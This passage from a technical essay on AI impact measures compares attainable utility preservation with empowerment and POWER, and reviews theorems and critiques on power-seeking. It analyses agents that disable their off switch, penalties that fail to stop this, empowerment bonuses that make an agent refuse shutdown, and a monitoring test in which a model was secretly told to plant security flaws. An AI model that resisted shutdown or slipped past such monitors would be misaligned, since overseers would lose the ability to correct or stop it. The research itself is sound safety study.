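The formula at the start of this section fails to produce this behaviour when shutdown is two steps away. Q_i(s, no-op) is the value of doing nothing now and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible. If staying on serves that goal, the best plan is to do nothing for one step and disable the switch on the next. Turner and colleagues calculate the value of disabling the switch now as 1/(1 − γ), or 250, and the value of waiting as γ/(1 − γ), or 249. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would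 have made it 250. Strictly, if the agent stays on throughout in both cases, the two values should be equal and the penalty zero. The key drew only a small penalty for the same reason.

Researchers fix this by simulating further inaction before comparing, which they call a rollout. In one simulation, the agent disables the switch, then does nothing for several steps and is still on at the end. In the other, it does nothing throughout and ends up off, so the penalty reflects the full difference. Rollouts require a model that predicts what happens when the agent does nothing, which the simple learning version of AUP does not need. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later step, so they miss any effect that arrives after it. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, with a discount.

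### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are simulated floors divided into squares. In four of them, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. Each world also has a side effect for which the researchers subtract 2 points in their evaluation, but the agent never observes this deduction.

In the first world, the shortest path pushes a crate into a corner. In the second, it runs into a pacing person. In the third, the agent shuts off after two steps unless it disables a switch, and it can't reach the goal in that time, so the best outcome is to leave the switch alone and fail the task. In the fourth, the vase is on a conveyor belt and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. In the fifth, a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent should not interfere with the pallet.

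By default the agent had 30 auxiliary functions, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. λ was 0.67 and γ was 0.996. The agent learned the Q-values over 6,000 episodes, of which the first 4,000 were entirely random exploration. The full version of AUP then used a perfect model of the world to plan nine steps ahead with rollouts. Turner and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time to find out which ones mattered:

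| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
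| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The second row isolates the effect of penalizing gains. Without that penalty, AUP still passes four tests and fails only the one with the switch. Relative reachability fails the same test, and it also fails the vase test because this version used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five with AUP's baseline and absolute differences, so the table is stronger evidence for those design choices than for measuring value instead of reachability.

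Turner and colleagues report that five random auxiliary functions were enough, even though the functions contained no information about crates or people. If the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of random functions before one happened to resemble the right goal. A simple calculation suggests why five were enough. Suppose a side effect puts half the states out of reach. A random function has an even chance of giving its highest reward to one of the lost states, so the chance that none of the five functions loses its highest-reward state is 1 in 32. This method therefore detects broad damage easily, but it is much more likely to miss damage that affects only a few states, however important they are to people.

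### How far the off-switch argument holds

The argument assumes that an agent that is off can achieve nothing. This is true if shutdown ends the episode and all reward stops, but some reward functions would keep giving reward. A function that rewards a clean floor has the same value in a clean room whether the robot is on or off, so it adds little to the penalty for avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the contrast between losses-only and absolute penalties disappears in another test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

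For the penalty to deter the agent from disabling its off switch, the agent also has to expect the shutdown. Suppose there is a 99% chance that someone is about to switch it off, and use the function that gives 1 per step. Doing nothing has an expected value of 2.5, and disabling the switch has a value of 250. The difference divided by SCALE is 99, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is about 66, far more than the reward from a task worth 1. If the chance of shutdown is only 1%, doing nothing has an expected value of 247.5 and the penalty is about 0.007. Disabling the switch would then add 0.01 to the expected reward from the same task, which exceeds the penalty. So this agent might disable the switch early, while shutdown still seems unlikely.

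*Towards a New Impact Measure* considers a similar case, in which the agent thinks it is unlikely to be shut down and then sees the person getting the off switch ready. From then on, the agent compares its actions with a world in which it is off, and the full penalty applies. But this helps only if the agent has not already disabled the switch.

Whether a losses-only penalty misses the gain depends on the baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' own off-switch test, losses-only penalties with the inaction baseline led the agent to disable the switch and absolute penalties did not, as the argument predicts. With the starting-state baseline, every penalty they tried, including the losses-only ones, kept the agent from disabling it. They think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible, which makes it a loss compared with a starting state where the switch works.

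Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent failed its off-switch test even though its penalty covered gains. The penalty's weight, λ, may explain this. The agent used a λ of 0.67 but left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues instead chose the best-performing weight from a range of 0.1 to 300. They could not test the stepwise baseline here because their way of calculating rollouts required a deterministic world, so the evidence that full AUP leaves the switch alone comes from its inventors.

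Penalizing gains also makes the agent less useful. Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing only losses would. *Towards a New Impact Measure* includes a proof that, if the auxiliary set contains every computable goal, an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. With a set that broad, the agent incurs a penalty for every action that helps with its task.

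According to the post, the penalty depends on how general the gain is. An agent that invents a widely applicable optimisation method becomes better at almost everything, so it incurs a much larger penalty than one that improves a single algorithm for its current task, which helps with little else. This is a reasonable defence if the auxiliary functions cover many different goals. If most of them are close to the task, even a narrow improvement will look general.

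### A larger test in SafeLife

The gridworlds have at most dozens of states. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also reports a test in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells in certain places or for removing red ones. Green cells earn it nothing, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent.

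Auxiliary rewards that assigned a random number to every state would have been impossible to learn from here. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward, then trained on the task with the AUP penalty, whose weight gradually rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version divided the penalty by the number of auxiliary functions instead of by SCALE.

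Turner compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. In the easiest task of creating grey cells, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects. With more green cells in the way, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward. In the task of removing red cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. AUP did best in a task where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, earning 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward with 39% of the side effects.

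A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random changes. But in the task with the yellow cells, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. As in the sushi experiment, the starting state is a poor baseline when the world changes by itself.

The choice of the single auxiliary function mattered. In the easiest task, Turner also tried a random projection of the image, without the learned compression, and it performed clearly worse. Compressing the image into more numbers usually led to more side effects, presumably because the agent learned the resulting Q-values poorly. Turner measured these results on the same levels the agents had trained on. None of the four tasks involved an off-switch, so the SafeLife results show that AUP can reduce damage in a large world but provide no evidence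 on whether penalizing gains keeps an agent correctable.

### Adjusting the weight during use

AUP gives no rule for choosing the penalty weight λ, and a value that suits one situation may be wrong in another. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati adjust λ while the agent is working. They also replace the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple checks. The penalty for each possible action is the sum of how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for a cautious default action. The agent scores each action itself, subtracts λ times the penalty, and chooses the action with the highest result.

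After each action, the controller observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ_next = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 good outcomes to undo the effect of one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after n actions is at most

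α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If λ* is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the guarantee after 300 actions is 3.7 percentage points above the target. The proof requires that the default action never causes a loss and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it. It makes no assumption about which situations the agent will meet.

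The method was tested on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the solutions, and each saw only four random files from the project. The default was the solution that took the least work.

| Method | Chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
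|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The controller stayed close to its targets, but at the 5% target the agent's solve rate was only 2.3 percentage points higher than if it had always chosen the default. The effect on reward varied in the other experiments. In one text-based adventure game with ethical choices, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the reward. In another game, a 10% target reduced them from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the agent kept 76% of its reward.

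Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed weight λ, in a gridworld where the number of animals the agent might harm rose and fell with the seasons. Both agents caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, but the one with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, while the one with the fixed weight earned 62. The fixed weight made its agent wait around in winter, when there were few animals to harm.

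The guarantee covers an average over many actions, so it suits very rare catastrophes poorly, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. AUP is meant to prevent irreversible mistakes, but this controller becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

The method also keeps AUP's absolute value, although the off-switch argument no longer directly supports it. If the default solution scores 0.6 with every overseer, a suspicious solution that scores 0.3 and an excellent one that scores 0.9 receive the same penalty. A large gain in AUP could mean that the agent had escaped shutdown, but here it may only mean that the overseers like the solution better, unless at least one of them scores whether people could still switch the agent off.

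## Whether empowerment and attainable utility measure the same thing

An agent rewarded for empowerment and penalised for gains in attainable utility works against itself only if the two quantities rise and fall together. They are hard to compare directly because empowerment is a single number for each state, while AUP measures changes in a separate value for each auxiliary reward function. Comparing them requires one number that summarises attainable utility across many goals.

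### Averaging attainable utility

Turner and colleagues defined such a number for their work on power-seeking. They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, which philosophers call the dispositional view, so they average a state's optimal value over many reward functions. Two adjustments turn this average into POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the optimal value of state s under reward function R, and the researcher chooses the distribution of reward functions to average over. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted total into a reward per step. Otherwise, the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

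Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state, which it can never leave, receives that state's reward forever, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two rooms will pick the better room for each reward function. The larger of two random numbers is 2/3 on average, so this agent's POWER is 2/3.

Turner and colleagues also work out a case in between. The agent can stay in one room or visit a second, but it must return from the second room on the next step. If the first room has the higher reward, the agent stays there. If the second does, the agent goes back and forth and collects the higher reward only every other step. The three states compare as follows:

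| State | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| One room to stay in, one to visit | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.588 | 1 bit |
| Two rooms to stay in | 2/3 | 0.667 | 1 bit |

Both measures rank the terminal state lowest. Empowerment does not distinguish the other two, because in both cases the agent can be in either room after any number of steps. POWER does distinguish them, because many goals require the agent to stay in one place, which it can't do in a room it can only visit.

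### Where the two measures agree

If an agent can reach any of k states in one step and stay there, its empowerment is log₂ k and its POWER, with the same random rewards, is k/(k + 1). Both rise with every added state, but at different rates. Doubling the number of states always adds one bit to empowerment, but it raises POWER by 0.133 when two states become four and by only 0.001 when 500 become 1,000. POWER also cannot exceed the average highest reward in the environment, while empowerment has no such ceiling. If a designer subtracted a weighted POWER term from empowerment, no single weight would make the two cancel everywhere.

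The two measures agree most closely when both cover only one step. Turner proves that, in a deterministic world with independent random rewards, POWER at γ = 0 is highest in the state with the most possible next states. One-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of possible next states, so the two measures rank states identically.

Randomness usually lowers both. On sheer ice, where the agent cannot influence where it goes, empowerment is zero and POWER is 1/2, the same as in a terminal state. The flickering lamp leaves empowerment unchanged but can lower POWER. Suppose the agent can settle in either of two rooms while a lamp flickers at random, and each combination of room and lamp state has its own random reward. The agent chooses the room but not the lamp state, so in either room it receives the average of two random rewards. POWER is the expected value of the better room, which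 is about 0.617, compared with 0.667 without the lamp. If the rewards did not depend on the lamp, POWER would stay at 0.667.

POWER therefore depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered is to be in the terminal state, that state has the most POWER. They respond by taking any distribution of reward functions and considering every way of rearranging which states get which rewards. If one state offers a copy of another's options plus others, the first state has more POWER than the second under at least as many rearrangements as it has less. In this sense, more options usually mean more POWER, but the count gives every rearrangement equal weight, and designers are not equally likely to choose each one.

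### What empowerment leaves out

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment gives the wrong answer in several simple environments. They first object that it needs a horizon n, which the MDP doesn't determine, and that it ignores the agent's discount rate. With n = 5, a state five steps away counts in full and one six steps away doesn't count at all, whereas with γ = 0.9, a reward keeps 59% of its value at five steps and 53% at six.

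POWER changes smoothly with γ, but γ still determines how much the distant future counts toward it. Turner's dissertation includes an environment in which one state has less POWER than another when γ is near 0 and more when γ is near 1. A designer who sets γ therefore faces much the same choice as one who sets n.

Empowerment sometimes has no limit as the horizon n grows. The appendix includes a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is even. This happens, for example, if an agent starts in a hall with two side rooms and has to move at every step. From the hall it can enter either room, and from a room it can only return to the hall. After an odd number of steps it could be in either room, so its empowerment is one bit. After an even number it must be in the hall, so its empowerment is zero. The agent's POWER, however, approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

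The appendix also describes choices that an agent can't make independently. Suppose a robot walks through one of two corridors and ends up in one of two rooms, where it stays. In one building, the left corridor leads only to the left room and the right corridor only to the right room. In a second building, each corridor leads to both rooms. Empowerment is one bit at the entrance of either building, whatever the horizon, because there are always two places the robot could be. But if a goal gives 1 for passing through the left corridor and 1 for reaching the right room, the robot can collect both rewards only in the second building. With random rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second. The difference shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, because the robot spends only one step in a corridor and every later step in a room.

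Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be repaired, and suggest measuring how much information actions carry about the whole sequence of states, rather than just the last one, for policies that always take the same action in the same state. The second building then has four possible routes and an empowerment of two bits, while the first has two routes and one bit. The hall with two side rooms has one bit at every horizon.

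The repaired measure still differs from POWER. Over two or more steps, an agent that can settle in either of two rooms can stay where it is, move to the other room and remain there, or go back and forth. These three routes give log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. But going back and forth is never better than staying in the room with the higher reward, so it adds nothing to POWER. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER for MDPs because its definition already uses optimal value.

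Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), who study people's sense of control, connect the two measures differently. They define control as how ready someone is to collect rewards before knowing what the rewards are, which is close to the idea behind POWER. Their measure, degree-ℓ empowerment, has a parameter ℓ that sets how much weight goes to the available actions and how much to whether the person can reach a desired outcome with certainty. If one formula can cover both ideas when ℓ changes, empowerment and attainable utility are better understood as related measures of control than as competing definitions.

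Empowerment and POWER also share the weakness of counting options that the agent doesn't know how to use. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. They illustrate this with an agent that has an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to one outcome, another action to a second, and all the rest to a third. The second state has more POWER and more empowerment (1.58 bits against 1). But an agent that learns by trying actions will almost certainly never find the two rare ones, so in practice it has more choice in the first state. Turner and colleagues define a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal one.

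### Penalising empowerment directly

If empowerment were a good substitute for attainable utility, a designer could get AUP's protection by penalizing empowerment instead of rewarding it. Amodei and colleagues considered this in 2016, before AUP existed. They wanted to keep an agent out of positions where it could easily cause harm, even if it never intended to. For example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. A penalty for damage applies only when the water spills, but a penalty for influence could apply when the robot brings in the bucket.

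They also explained why the idea would not work as written. Suppose an agent can press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. Because it has only two actions, its empowerment is at most one bit, the same limit as if the button switched off a single lamp. Now suppose an agent has four actions, and someone records each one it takes in a notebook. After ten steps, the notebook contains one of about a million possible sequences, so the agent's empowerment is 20 bits, the highest possible value, even though it has affected only the notebook.

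Attainable utility does not automatically avoid these problems. If every complete state of the world gets its own random reward, the blackout is just one more state, and each version of the notebook is another. But a designer can choose the auxiliary reward functions, such as one function per house, which gives reward while that house has power. A button that permanently cuts off one house then changes attainable utility for one of the million functions, while a button that cuts off every house changes it for all of them. None of the functions involves the notebook. With empowerment, the designer can leave the notebook out of the sensor reading, but no choice of sensor can make the blackout count for more than one bit.

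In Amodei and colleagues' last example, an agent penalised for its empowerment has a reason to destroy a vase now, because doing so removes its option of breaking the vase later. AUP discourages this because it penalises changes in what the agent can achieve compared with doing nothing, which would leave the vase intact. The 2016 proposal instead penalises the amount of influence the agent has. A designer could bring the two closer by penalising the absolute change in empowerment compared with doing nothing, so that destroying the vase would incur a penalty.

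A penalty on the amount of influence would also obstruct the task, since the agent needs influence over whatever it is working on. The designer could exempt those parts of the world and penalise empowerment over the rest, but would then have to specify in advance what the task may affect.

*Conservative Agency*, by Turner and colleagues, raises a different objection to the proposal, that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. The paper gives no example, but a robot in a long corridor can illustrate the point. With n = 2 and one cell per action, the robot can reach five cells and has 2.32 bits of empowerment. If the designer defines each action as a walk of up to two cells, the robot can reach nine cells and has 3.17 bits, although its body and speed are the same. Removing a duplicate action, however, does not change the robot's empowerment.

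When Turner repeated this passage in his dissertation, he replaced the objection about encoding with one about the arbitrary horizon. In the corridor, the two objections are equivalent because n counts actions rather than time. Attainable utility has a similar problem if the agent discounts once per action, since an agent with longer strides then reaches every goal with less discounting. The designer can correct this by discounting according to the time each action takes.

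### Gaining options and exchanging them

A penalty on changes in empowerment would still differ from AUP, because an agent can replace all its options without changing how many it has.

Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a robot towards the left wing of a building, and the robot can step off into the right wing. The door to each wing locks behind the robot, and each entrance leads to four rooms, so the robot's empowerment is two bits at either entrance. If it steps off, it loses access to the four rooms on the left and gains access to the four on the right.

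Suppose AUP has eight auxiliary functions, one for each room, and each gives a reward of 1 for entering its room. If the robot steps off the belt, four attainable utilities fall to zero and the other four rise from zero by the same amount. The average doesn't change, but AUP adds up the absolute values of the changes, so PENALTY is twice SCALE. With λ at 0.67, AUP subtracts 1.34 from the robot's reward, which is more than the robot would get from a task with a reward of 1.

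The penalty is smaller if the auxiliary functions give random rewards to every room, because when a function's best room becomes unreachable, the other wing usually has a fairly good one. With γ close to 1, the attainable reward per step changes by about 0.18 on average, compared with a typical value of 0.8, and the penalty is about 0.15. The robot is still penalized for an exchange that changes neither its empowerment nor its POWER.

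The same point holds in general. Turner treats AUP's auxiliary functions as a random sample from a distribution of goals. The penalty is then an estimate of what he calls the attainable utility distance, the average absolute difference between what the agent could achieve after acting and after doing nothing. This average is always at least as large as the absolute difference between the two averages:

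average of |change| ≥ |average change|

If one attainable utility rises by 3 and another falls by 3, the distance, which is the average absolute change, is 3, while the absolute value of the average change is 0. The two are equal only when no two goals change in opposite directions. With independent random rewards, the average change is proportional to the change in POWER. An action that raises or lowers POWER compared with doing nothing therefore always has a positive distance. So does an action that raises some attainable utilities and lowers others but leaves POWER the same.

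An empowerment bonus and an AUP penalty therefore conflict only when the agent gains more options than it loses. When it exchanges options for an equal number of others, the bonus stays the same and only the penalty affects its choice.

### Gains that can wait

Not every net gain matters much to either measure. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most

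(1 − γ) × (c − b)

where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.004 at γ = 0.996. For comparison, a terminal state and a state with two lasting options differ by 0.167.

In the proof, an agent starts in the worse of the two states and can move to the better one in one step, earning at least the lowest reward, b, on the way. Its POWER is therefore at least (1 − γ)b + γ × POWER(better state). This puts the gap in POWER between the two states at no more than (1 − γ) × (POWER(better state) − b), which is at most (1 − γ)(c − b) because POWER can't exceed c. The proof uses only the move from the worse state to the better one, so the limit on how much an agent gains by taking an opportunity now holds whenever the opportunity will certainly still be there on the next step, even if the agent can't undo its choice.

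AUP uses total rewards rather than rewards per step, so its raw penalty doesn't shrink in the same way. Turner shows that, with auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, the attainable utility distance between two states is less than 1 if each can be reached from the other in one step. For other pairs of states, the distance can be almost 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996. The penalty for ordinary movement is therefore small compared with the penalty for an irreversible change.

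A similar argument works for empowerment. An agent that is one step from a better state can use its first action to get there and has n − 1 actions left. Its n-step empowerment is therefore lower than the better state's by at most the amount that the nth step adds there. On an open floor, the nth step adds 1.38 bits when n is 2 and 0.29 bits when n is 10. In a finite deterministic world where the agent can stand still, the nth step adds nothing once n is large enough, because the agent can already reach every state it will ever reach.

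On either measure, a far-sighted robot therefore gains little by taking the key now, unless the caretaker is about to remove it. In the extreme case of γ = 1, Turner proves that an agent able to stay where it is can't expect any action to raise its POWER, because its POWER already includes everything it could gain later.

When doing nothing leaves the agent's situation as it is, a long-sighted drive gives it little reason to hurry and AUP charges little for any gain. The bonus and the penalty conflict most strongly over options that are about to disappear, and an agent's ability to keep running just before a shutdown is one of these. The table compares the results of several actions with those of doing nothing, using n-step empowerment without the repair:

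| Action | Empowerment | POWER | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a state with no way out | Falls | Falls | Large |
| Take a key that is about to disappear | Rises | Rises | Large |
| Take a key that will still be there later, with a long horizon | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Small |
| Exchange four rooms for four others | Same | Same | Large with one function per room, smaller with random functions |
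| Become able to stay in a room it could only visit | Same | Rises | Positive |
| Enter the building where both corridors lead to both rooms, instead of the other building | Same | Rises | Positive |
| Move to a place where a lamp flickers | Same | Falls if the goals involve the lamp | Positive if the auxiliary functions involve the lamp |

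## What each design implies about power-seeking

A robot that needs a mop from the storeroom takes the key as a means of getting the mop, and has no further use for the key once it has the mop. A robot with an empowerment drive seeks power as an end, because it earns reward for the options the key provides. It therefore takes the key even if it needs nothing from the storeroom, and has a reason to keep it afterwards.

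The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that power helps them achieve other goals. Some critics object that people want power because evolution selected for that desire, and that AI systems will not share this history. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replies that the argument doesn't depend on AI systems resembling humans, because a system with a problematic objective has an incentive by default to seek power as a means to that objective. An empowerment drive adds the intrinsic motive that these critics thought was missing, because it makes options valuable to the agent in themselves.

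### The theorem on a small map

Turner and colleagues illustrate their power-seeking theorems with a small map. If the robot were on this map, it would start at a fork where it can go left, go right or switch itself off. Each side has a hall leading to two rooms. On the right the robot can stay in either room, while on the left it can stay in one room but only visit the other. It can't return to the fork, and once off, it stays off.

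Suppose we pair each place on the left with its counterpart on the right. For any reward function that makes going left strictly best, swapping the rewards within each pair makes going right strictly best, because the robot can then do on the right everything it could previously do on the left, for the same rewards. For example, if the two rooms on the left each give a reward of 1 per step and everywhere else gives 0, the robot goes left before the swap and right after it.

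When the robot already prefers to go right, the swap sometimes fails to change its choice. Suppose the reward is 1 in the right-hand counterpart of the visit-only room, 0.8 in the visit-only room itself, and 0 everywhere else. The robot goes right and collects 1 per step. After the swap, the reward of 1 is in the visit-only room, where the robot can collect only 0.5 per step on average. The reward of 0.8 is in a room on the right where the robot can stay, so it still goes right.

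Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, but some that favour right have no partner that favours left. "Most" reward functions favour keeping options open in the sense that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour going right as going left. If each place has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and only the long-run average counts, going right is best for about 47% of reward functions, left for 29% and switching off for 24%.

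The result assumes that the environment is a finite MDP in which one action's options contain a relabelled copy of another's, and that the agent follows an optimal policy. Its use of "most" also depends on the equal weighting of rearrangements discussed earlier.

Exact copies are rare in larger environments, so Turner and colleagues prove another theorem for agents that maximise average reward. It compares only the long-run patterns of behaviour the agent can settle into. Designers often represent shutdown as a single terminal state, so if the agent could settle in several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities. If rewards are independent and random and the agent could stay in k other states, the probability that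 the terminal state is best is at most 1/(k + 1).

Turner and colleagues also note that their theorem for average reward predicts where agents end up but not which route they take. In one of their environments, seeking POWER (the average ability to achieve goals) is a detour for most reward functions, because a few goals with very high values can raise the average. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

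### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely follow optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability, which means that changing a parameter can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another. In one toy example, the decision-maker receives a number from 1 to 6, chooses outcome A if the number is 1, and chooses outcome B otherwise. It doesn't optimise anything, but it chooses B for five of the six numbers. A decision-maker that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the paper's theorem does not apply to it.

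If a living agent has far more outcomes available to it than a dead one, most settings of a retargetable decision-maker lead it to stay alive. Turner notes in his dissertation that useful training processes are often retargetable, since developers want to train the same kind of system for many tasks. He also reports a lower bound on the strength of this tendency, and finds that a greater proportion of settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

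These counts treat an agent's goal as if it could be anything, but training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns a goal from this set and then must choose whether to shut down in a new situation. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. Goals that differ only in situations the agent never met are equally consistent with its training rewards, so a counting argument can still be made about those situations.

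### Shutdown under an empowerment drive

All these results describe a tendency across goals, and a particular goal can be an exception. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives an example on the map with the fork. Being off is worth 3 per step, each room on the left 2 and each room on the right 1, so an optimal agent switches itself off.

We can now add an empowerment bonus of β per bit at every step. An agent that is off has only one possible future, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero bits. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly describes a destroyed agent as having only one strategy left, doing nothing. In the left-hand room where it can stay, the agent has one bit of empowerment, so its reward for staying there is 2 + β per step. If β is greater than 1, the agent no longer switches itself off.

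Whatever the task reward is, an empowerment bonus favours staying on, as long as the agent has some influence while it is on. This conclusion doesn't depend on how many goals make shutdown a bad choice. The task reward can still outweigh the bonus, and an agent with no action that affects the switch can't resist shutdown. But when the agent can resist, the bonus gives it an added reason to do so. The agents in Salge and colleagues' experiments kept away from lava for the same reason.

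How strong that reason is depends on the designer's settings. An agent with |A| actions and a horizon of n steps can choose among at most |A|ⁿ sequences, so its empowerment can't exceed n log₂ |A| bits. The bonus for staying on forever is therefore at most

β × n × log₂ |A| / (1 − γ)

With four actions, three steps and β = 0.01, this limit is 0.6 when γ is 0.9. The agent will therefore shut itself down if a task with a reward of 1 requires it. When γ is 0.99, the limit is 6, and the bonus may be large enough for the agent to refuse. A low weight on empowerment therefore does not guarantee that a far-sighted agent will accept shutdown. Rewarding only the change in empowerment is safer here, since shutdown would then cause a one-time loss of at most 0.06.

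A short horizon can also make the agent slow to respond to a coming shutdown. Suppose it looks three steps ahead, the shutdown will happen in ten steps, and the switch is five steps away. An agent that only compares the empowerment of neighbouring states won't detect the shutdown until it is too late to reach the switch. A short horizon doesn't protect against a planner that adds up empowerment over all future steps, because empowerment is zero at every step after shutdown. This lowers the total even if each individual value is calculated only three steps ahead.

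### What the critics dispute

Thorstad separates several claims that are often called instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for nearly any goal. Power might increase agents' chances of achieving many goals, but they still might not pursue it. They might also pursue some power, but not enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs the strongest of these claims, and that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it.

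Thorstad also questions what counting rearrangements can show about a real agent. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but this doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions creates more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime any more likely. He thinks the same applies to an intelligent agent that learns its values from reasonably good training.

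Another of his objections uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. With 1,000 such states and independent random rewards, the best place to stay would be in Dreamland for more than 99% of reward functions on the small map. If real agents would behave this way, designers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. If they would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is not good evidence about what agents do, which also casts doubt on the original argument about shutdown.

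Krakovna and Kramar's results answer part of this, because they count only the goals that training leaves open. The remaining disagreement is about how training generalises. Many goals remain possible in a new situation if training fixes an agent's values only in the situations it covers, but far fewer do if the agent learns something like human moral concepts. To support the second view, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. But this shows only what the model says when asked, and Turner's dissertation notes that an AI could know what people want without acting on it.

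Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim without using MDPs. He represents a choice as a decision tree whose branches lead to sets of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent's utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it, and will accept some risk to reach it. Staying alive usually gives an agent the larger set, because a living agent can get roughly the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

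Tarsney concedes that few real choices are so clear, and proves that no ranking by power can cover every choice and still predict what such agents will do. His proof compares ruling out one outcome with making one more likely. With ten outcomes, the agent can either eliminate one and leave the others equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 3/12 while the rest have 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the others equally gets an expected utility of 1 from eliminating an outcome and 0.92 from raising one's probability. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 0.11 and 0.25, so which option counts as more power depends on the agent's goal.

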